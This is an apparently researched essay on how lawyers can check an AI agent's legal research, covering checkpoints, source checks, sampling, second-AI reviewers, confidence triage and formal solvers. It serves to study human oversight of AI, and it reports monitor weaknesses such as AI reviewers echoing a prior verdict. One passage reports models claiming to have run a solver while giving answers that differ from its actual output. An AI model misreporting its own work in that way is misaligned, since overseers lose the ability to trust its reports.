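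Perhaps the most serious danger is that reviewers stop questioning a step once it is approved. Zhou and colleagues' method treats everything before a successful check as correct and searches only later steps for errors. If a lawyer does the same and misses the problem with the date at the facts check, nobody will look at it again.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lawyer has a 50% chance of catching the wrong date at the facts check, and would have the same chance at a single final review. If the lawyer never returns to approved facts, the checkpoints catch no more wrong dates than the single review. If the lawyer does recheck the facts, and has a 30% chance of catching a missed date at each of the two later checks (the application check and the final review), the total chance rises to about 76%.

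The same problem arises when the question is too narrow. Suppose the lawyer approves "Is the claim for breach of contract out of time?" at the facts check. The company might also be able to sue for negligence, which can have a different deadline. The agent wouldn't look for that deadline, and the lawyer might not think of it after approving the question.

Legal work often changes direction like this, as it did for the law students recorded by Das and colleagues. The legal professionals in that project preferred using AI for support, such as finding blind spots and suggesting alternatives, to having it carry out a whole task. Das and colleagues therefore propose that AI should support lawyers at decision points. This fits the idea of checkpoints, but they didn't test whether such support reduces errors.

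Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people's idea of a correct answer often shifted as the agent worked. A lawyer who reviews at checkpoints may therefore approve the facts by one standard and the conclusion by another, whereas a final review lets the lawyer apply the latest standard to everything. To address this, the lawyer can ask at each checkpoint whether anything found since the last one changes the question or the facts.

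Checking in stages can also make the lawyer lose sight of the whole. Shorter stages are quicker to confirm, but participants in the Microsoft studies felt lost when a display separated the results from the process that produced them. A lawyer who returns to the memo after two days may have forgotten why the delivery date mattered. The agent could keep the approved question, facts and rule at the top of every later check, as long as the lawyer can still change them.

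Some errors appear only when the parts are considered together. Suppose the client's file contains a 2021 email in which the consultancy promised to correct its report, and the court in one of the cases held that such a promise can pause the limitation period. The email looks unimportant at the facts check, and the case looks like background at the authorities check. Each stage is accurate, but the memo is wrong if nobody connects the email to the case. The design therefore still needs a final review of the whole memo, and approving the last two steps would not be enough.

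### Fixed checkpoints or checks based on risk?

Developers often let working agents run only a few steps between checks. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people responsible for 86 agents in regular use or on trial. They found that 68% of the agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened and 47% ran fewer than five, though only 60 of the 86 respondents answered that question. For a limitation memo, the four checks reduce the longest unchecked stretch to five steps, from twelve with a single final review.

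The developers limited their agents mainly to make them more reliable. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 16 used workflows that followed a predefined sequence. This shows that frequent human intervention was workable in 2025, but not that it caught more errors than a final review would have. Agents can now handle much longer tasks, so developers may let them run longer.

Because a fixed checkpoint is predictable, a firm can write one question for it, train its lawyers to answer it and compare the answers across memos. But an agent's steps can vary, so "after step 3" may not mean the same thing in every run. The firm should define the checkpoint by the task, for example "before the agent searches for authorities".

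The alternative is to have the agent stop only when the risk is high. The article that Filevine supplied to National Law Review proposes a traffic-light scheme for law firms:

- **Green:** the agent can handle intake routing, document organisation and basic scheduling by itself.
- **Yellow:** the agent can draft research memos, medical chronologies and demand letters, but a lawyer decides what to do with them. For a chronology, the lawyer checks the extracted facts before it becomes final.
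- **Red:** the agent may not act by itself in final settlement negotiations, court appearances, matters on which a company's survival depends, or the final decision on a strategy that could end a case.

The article also recommends a release gate, under which no agent may email a client, an opposing lawyer or a court until a person has clicked to release the message.

The release gate is a sensible minimum, and California's guidance already requires a lawyer to approve anything that goes to a court. The colours are harder to apply. The limitation memo is yellow because it is research, but the client may use it to decide whether to sue, which suggests it should be red. The scheme also classifies whole tasks, but the error is in a single step that a firm could easily mistake for document organisation, which is green.

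Even the article's green example carries some risk. The agent identifies a new client's email, creates a folder and flags it for a conflicts check, which establishes whether the firm already acts for someone on the other side. If the agent records the wrong company name, the check could miss a conflict. The firm should therefore rate each step by how much harm an error would cause, rather than by how routine the step looks.

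An agent can't be relied on to decide when it needs help, because it won't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. In the *Magentic-UI* experiment, the agent failed about 70% of the tasks when it worked alone, but when it could ask a better-informed simulated user for help, it did so in only 10%. Current agents may judge their own limits better, but at step 2 of the memo, the agent saw nothing ambiguous about the invoice, so it had no reason to stop.

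Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues combined the two approaches. An AI model scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, experts would not review errors the model was confident about. For limitation memos, a firm could make the facts check compulsory and use risk to decide which other steps a lawyer should see. It could also run automated checks at the same points.

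### When one final review is better

A single review at the end is often better for short tasks. If an agent drafts a two-page letter in five minutes, a lawyer can more easily read the whole letter and ask for another version than approve an outline, a list of facts and a draft. The same applies to brainstorming, where a bad idea does little harm and the lawyer may not know which ideas are useful until they have seen them all.

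A single review at the end is also better when the parts make sense only together. A lawyer can't judge the tone of a settlement letter from a list of its arguments. And if most errors come late, for example in formatting or wording, early checks take time without finding them.

A lawyer who knows the client's file well may not need a separate facts check, because the wrong date would stand out in the finished memo. A lawyer who plans to open the delivery email and all seven authorities anyway loses little by checking them in one sitting, with the whole argument in view.

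The limitation memo is long and depends heavily on one date, which justifies a facts check as well as a final review. Under the earlier assumptions of 98% accuracy and perfect checking, those two checks would save about half as many redone steps as all four would. The lawyer could leave the authorities until the end and open only those the memo relies on, plus any rejected case that looks important.

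The firm would also have to decide what the agent should do when no lawyer is available. An agent that reaches the facts check at two in the morning could wait until nine, but that would lose most of the benefit of running it overnight. Or it could continue with provisional facts and list them at the top of the finished memo, marked as unapproved. The lawyer would check those facts first in the morning and read the rest only if the dates matched the file.

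## What can be checked without reading the whole record?

A lawyer may have an hour to review the finished limitation memo. Reading the record would take 25 minutes of that, without checking any sources. The lawyer could instead check the memo directly against its sources, or read a one-page sheet of what the answer depends on. The firm could also check a random sample of the agent's work, pass the memo to a second AI model, or use software to test its logic. Some of these methods would probably catch the wrong date, but others almost certainly wouldn't.

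### Working back from the finished memo

A reviewer can start a source check with the statements that the answer depends on. Statements of law need a supporting authority, and statements of fact need a supporting document from the client's file.

A lawyer who does this check carelessly can approve the wrong date. Suppose the memo gives 20 November 2020 as the date the claim arose and cites invoice 5. The lawyer opens the invoice, sees that date and might stop there. But the invoice shows only when the consultancy sent its last bill. The memo's date is right only if that bill started the limitation period, which is a question of law, so the lawyer also has to open the authority on when the period starts. Under that authority, time runs from delivery, so the lawyer then looks for the delivery email. If the authority takes ten minutes to check and the email takes one, these two steps take 11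 minutes.

Checking the sources a memo cites won't reveal a case that the memo leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* cites a New York judge who sees such omissions as a major problem in AI-generated filings, some of which ignore controlling decisions of the state's own appeal court.

Software can do part of a source check. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how well AI agents find bad citations. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions.

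| Kind of error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | Over 80% |
| The case name and the reference belong to different cases | Over 80% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% |
| The quotation differs from the original by a word or two | 95.2% |
| The case doesn't support the point | 83.2% |

The last figure may make GPT-5 look better than it is. Only 42 of the 300 AI-written statements were right, so an agent that flagged nearly all of them would have scored well.

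GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct, which is about three false alarms for every two correct warnings. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Claude Code agent, caught only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its warnings were correct. Real briefs probably contain fewer bad citations than these excerpts did, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings.

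Many of the false alarms were correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. The test included 132 of these, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as errors, while Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds. Free databases also often lack official page numbers, which helps explain the poor result for wrong pages. A checker built on a commercial database should do better on both counts. More computing time would also help. In three of the categories, over a third of the errors GPT-5 missed were ones it hadn't finished checking when it reached its 30-step limit.

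None of these tools would flag the limitation memo, because its seven citations are correct. A citation checker is still worth running on a long brief, because it can show the lawyer the worst problems first. In California, under *Noland*, the lawyer would still have to read every cited authority before filing.

### A sheet of requirements and assumptions

A short sheet can list what must be true for the memo's answer to be right, with the evidence for each point. For the limitation memo it might look like this:

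| Question | Agent's answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which event starts the period? | The last invoice | None; the agent assumed this |
| When did that event happen? | 20 November 2020 | Invoice 5 |
| Which other events in the file could start it? | Delivery of the report, 3 March 2020; four earlier invoices | Delivery email; invoices 1 to 4 |
| How long is the period? | Six years | Statute |
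| When will the client file? | 1 June 2026 | Client's instructions |

The top row shows the lawyer the error, and the third row gives the correct date. A lawyer who knew the rule would probably notice the problem in under a minute. One who didn't would at least see that the agent had no authority for the point the whole answer depends on.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool designed with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, which reviews up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. The person being sued usually hasn't responded, so court staff have to look for defects themselves. They spend about four minutes on each case and have more than a dozen legal requirements to verify. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had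 defects that should have prevented any judgment, in some cases because the claim was filed too late.

The assistant takes each requirement in turn, finds relevant quotations in the case file, and confirms that they appear there before writing a recommendation. The user sees "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", a short explanation, and a link to the page. One requirement is that the creditor sued within four years of the debtor's last payment, which is very close to the question in the limitation memo.

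In a test of the assistant, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Those who had the assistant were 25.9% faster per requirement on average, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. On the last payment and limitation period, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%.

Most of that improvement came from students wrongly rejecting fewer sound cases rather than catching more defective ones, which makes it less reassuring. The published rates imply about 42 wrong rejections on this requirement without the assistant and 23 with it. Of the 32 defective claims, students caught 29 without the assistant and 31 with it. The benefit was larger when a creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Students caught 61% of those defects without the assistant and 94% with it.

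Students who used the AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right. Both groups worked from the same list of requirements, so the experiment can measure the effect of the AI's recommendations and quotations but not of the list.

The Los Angeles list has a big advantage over the requirements lists in the Microsoft experiment, which relied on the agent's own account of its work. Lawyers wrote the Los Angeles list in advance from the statute, so it already includes the event that starts the time limit. A law firm could write a similar list for limitation questions, with a row labelled "date of delivery of the defective work". The agent could still enter the wrong date, but the lawyer would know what to look for in the file.

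A list written in advance works only for questions that recur. It also can't include a requirement that nobody thought of, such as the separate deadline for a negligence claim.

### How many items to sample

Suppose an agent has extracted the renewal date from each of 1,000 similar supply contracts. A lawyer checks *n* of them at random and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample is:

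(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean sample would be less likely still. Taking logarithms gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Contracts checked, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong dates in 1,000 contracts, at most | Time at ten minutes each |
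|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 100 | 5 hours |
| 60 | About 5% | About 50 | 10 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | About 10 | 50 hours |

Checking all 1,000 items would take 167 hours. Opinion 512 lets lawyers test a subset, and the formula gives its size once the firm has decided how many errors the client can tolerate. If the lawyer finds one error in 60, the upper bound on the error rate rises to nearly 8%.

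The calculation assumes that the lawyer notices every error in the sample. If the lawyer catches only 60% of them, the bound becomes about 5/*n*. Finding no errors in 60 contracts would then be consistent with an error rate of just over 8%.

The sample must also be random, and its items reasonably independent. The first 60 contracts in a folder might all use one supplier's template and so reveal little about the others. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether an organisation can rely on an agent. Under this method, repeated runs on the same case don't count as new cases, and any important change to the agent requires a fresh test. A firm would therefore have to sample again when the vendor changed the model.

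Sampling suits a repeated task like the contracts, but not a single novel brief. *From Process to Evidence* points out that a generated document is one piece of writing, not a sample from a larger set, so a judgment about it doesn't generalise. The parts of a brief aren't interchangeable either. A lawyer who picked three of the limitation memo's twelve steps at random would have only a 25% chance of picking step 2, and the other eleven would look fine.

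Sampling across many memos is more useful. If the agent takes the starting date from an invoice in 10% of limitation memos, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of these memos. The firm could then correct the recurring error, but this client's memo would probably not be in the sample.

### A second AI as reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, and they miss errors independently, the share that gets past both is:

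0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

Two AI models may well share blind spots, particularly if they are versions of the same model. Suppose neither can see a fifth of all errors, and each catches 75% of the rest, so that each still catches 60% overall. The share that gets past both is now:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25² = 25%

If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 40% get through.

A recent experiment gives some reason for optimism about errors that contradict a document. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models act as judges in 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers misstated one procedural fact in one side's arguments, such as the lower court's decision, but gave the AI judge a record with the correct fact. Only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the false one.

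The wrong date in the limitation memo is harder to catch than that, because no document contradicts the date on invoice 5.

The same models did much worse when they had to judge an argument instead of looking up a fact. Acting as senior reviewers for a scientific conference, they read each paper along with four reviews. Three reviews were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth was specific and supported it. The models sided with the vague majority on 20% to 71% of papers, depending on the model. Telling them to decide independently reduced the average from 48% to 28%.

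Under the ordinary instructions, a second AI reviewer with access to the same paper and reviews then made the final decision. It agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. A firm that shows a second model the first model's conclusion may therefore get the same conclusion back. The firm would do better to give the second model the client's file and ask it to work out the deadline from scratch. If the two deadlines differ, a lawyer can find out why.

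Omissions seem to be a weak point for AI reviewers, as they are for source checks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers of AI-written clinical notes and found them worse at noticing missing information than errors in the text. Five kinds of remedy, including different prompts and extra votes, didn't make them usable for finding omissions in a single note. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In a separate study the paper cites, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors in draft messages to patients.

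Some evidence suggests that a reviewer with the right documents would help. Wang and colleagues judged that independent AI reviewers reading the evidence the agents had ignored were among the controls that could have addressed most of the failures they traced, but they didn't test such reviewers. To check the limitation memo, the second model would need the delivery email as well as the memo.

A reviewer seeing only the finished work can also approve a right answer reached by bad reasoning. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two AI models that calculate the same correct stroke-risk score for a patient. One reads in the notes that the patient has high blood pressure, and the other guesses it from a kidney test. A lucky right answer does no harm to a single client, but it matters more when a firm uses past results to decide how much to trust the agent on the next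 matter.

### Deciding which answers need a lawyer

A firm could have an AI model sort the work, so that lawyers review only the answers most likely to be wrong. Chatrath and colleagues tested the simplest version of this. The agent states how confident it is in each answer, a person reviews every answer below a chosen level, and the rest go through unreviewed. The share of answers that end up right is:

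reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of human review

One test used 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly on its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% reliability, a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. For 1,000 questions, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews, even though the two models were almost equally accurate on their own.

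The difference arises because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better predictor of whether its answers were right. The published figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. A firm choosing between two legal agents should therefore compare how well each one's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as how often each is right.

The researchers chose the confidence level using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability was above the target. GLM-5.2's estimated reliability was 76.2% with only 10.9% of its answers reviewed, but it failed because its lower bound, 72.5%, was not above the target.

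The comparison is less exact than the percentages make it look, because some systems used too few confidence levels for the researchers to set the amount of review precisely. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five and could meet the target only by sending every answer to a person. With the chosen settings, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 both ended up well above 76%.

A more serious problem is that nobody measured the human reviewers' accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues assumed it would be 90%. They calculate that Sonnet 5 would still pass with 67.7% accuracy from reviewers, but GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%. In the last Microsoft experiment, people judged 73% to 77% of an agent's answers correctly. If legal reviewers did no better on the difficult cases sent to them, Sonnet 5 would still pass but GPT-5.4 would not.

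A target of 76% would also be far too low for advice on whether a client can still sue. At a target of 85%, people had to review more than 90% of every system's answers, so there is little reason to sort them.

This method would probably miss the wrong date, because the agent did not identify anything doubtful about the invoice. Confident legal mistakes are common enough to worry about. In the Indian contract law test described earlier, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found a high-confidence error rate of 6.7% for ChatGPT, the best of the three systems, and 15.0% for Perplexity.

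### Testing the conclusion with logic

In formal checking, someone translates the rule, the facts and the conclusion into logic. A program called a solver then works out whether they can all be true together. The limitation memo could become:

- Rule: a claim is in time only if the filing date is no later than the start date plus six years.
- Start date: the day the consultancy delivered the defective report.
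- Facts: delivery on 3 March 2020, filing on 1 June 2026.
- Conclusion: the claim is in time.

The solver would report that these statements contradict each other, which would expose the error. But if the agent does the translation, it will probably define the start date as the date of the last invoice. The statements will then be consistent, and the solver will approve the wrong memo after confirming only that its arithmetic is right.

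The check becomes useful if a lawyer writes the rule once and the agent can supply only the facts. The agent would then have to fill in a "delivery date" field. It could still enter the invoice date instead, but the lawyer would only have to compare that one field with the file.

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes building legal AI around this kind of check. A language model translates the law into a formal language and suggests an analysis, and a separate program rejects any step that doesn't follow. The formal language extends Catala, a programming language for statutes in which a general rule applies unless an exception does. If two exceptions apply at once, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing between them. Writing French family benefit rules in Catala has exposed a bug in the official software.

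A program can check legal reasoning written in a formal language, but what it can guarantee depends on the legal question. For calculations such as deadlines and taxes, it can prove that the result follows from the rules as written in that language. Other rules are open-textured, meaning that their words don't settle every case. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a toy car. For these rules, the program can check only that the argument addresses every required point and that each step follows from the last, so people can still disagree about the premises.

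The limitation memo needs both guarantees. Adding six years to a date is a calculation, but whether the consultancy's 2021 promise to correct its report pauses the limitation period might depend on how a court interprets the email.

Chen and colleagues built and tested L4M, a system that decides criminal cases under Chinese law (*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, 2025). One AI agent reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer, and each extracts facts and relevant statutes. A solver checks whether the facts satisfy the statutes. If it finds a contradiction, it returns the smallest set of conflicting statements, and the agents have up to three attempts to fix them.

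L4M was better than the other systems tested at choosing the right statutes. Its predicted prison sentences were wrong by an average of 17.3 months, compared with 25.3 months without the solver. Claude 4 Sonnet did slightly better without any solver, at 16.0 months. L4M had the smallest error, 12.1 months, only when the researchers supplied the correct statutes. The solver seems to help, but it can't correct for starting from the wrong law. Chen and colleagues also warn that a mistake in extracting the facts carries through to the result, as happens after step 2 of the memo.

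### When the translation goes wrong

The main objection to formal checking is that the translation can be wrong even when the logic is perfect. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real nondisclosure agreements. Five AI models translated the text into logic and wrote code for a solver to determine whether a statement followed from a clause, contradicted it, or did neither. The solver's answers were right 74.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 42.1% and 60.3% of the time with the other four models.

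Some translations included rules that weren't in the contract. One clause only required a party to return materials on request, but the model added obligations that would continue after the agreement ended. A lawyer who saw only the solver's verdict wouldn't know that the model had added them.

When asked to run the logic in the solver and report the result, the models also answered as if they had done so, but their answers differed from the solver's actual output in 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model. A law firm should therefore take the result from the solver's own log, not from the model's account of it.

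Even people found it hard to say what a contract strictly implies, and two annotators agreed on 81% of the examples. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples from an existing collection using strict logic, 71 statements previously labelled as following from the contract no longer qualified, because each needed an assumption the contract didn't state. A lawyer would often accept such an assumption without noticing it.

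*Know Your Limits* proposes using this strictness to help the lawyer. When the solver can't reach a conclusion, it would find the smallest set of extra assumptions it needs, and the lawyer would accept or reject them. For the limitation memo, one assumption might be that time runs from the last invoice. The top row of the requirements sheet covers the same point, but the solver would identify it even if the agent hadn't listed it. The researchers haven't tested the idea with lawyers.

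A firm can also test a translated rule before relying on it. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a system similar to L4M that runs known cases through its formal rules to see whether the expected provisions apply. A firm could do the same with decided limitation cases. If its rule counts time from the last invoice but the court counted from delivery, the test could reveal the mistake.

### Databases that track each version of a law

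A perfectly translated rule is no use if it is out of date, so some databases store each version of a legal provision with the dates it applied and the act that changed it.

How the agent searches such a database also matters, since a free-text search could return the wrong version. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) specifies a fixed set of requests that an agent can make, such as asking for the version of a provision in force on a given date. The AI model interprets the lawyer's question, helps find the right provision and writes the answer. Ordinary software carries out the requests, so the same request always returns the same text. The log records which version the agent used and which act produced it. A lawyer could check both in a minute or two without reading the agent's reasoning.

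De Martim reports no test of how well this design works, and it depends on the database being complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) compares AI reviewers with a simple lookup that flags every clause the database marks as replaced. Because a lookup can't flag a replacement that nobody recorded, the study also tests both after removing up to half of the database's links.

For the limitation memo, such a database could confirm that the six-year rule was in force on the relevant dates. It would not correct the starting date, because the delivery date is in an email in the client's file and, as de Martim makes clear, this approach covers which law applies and not what happened.
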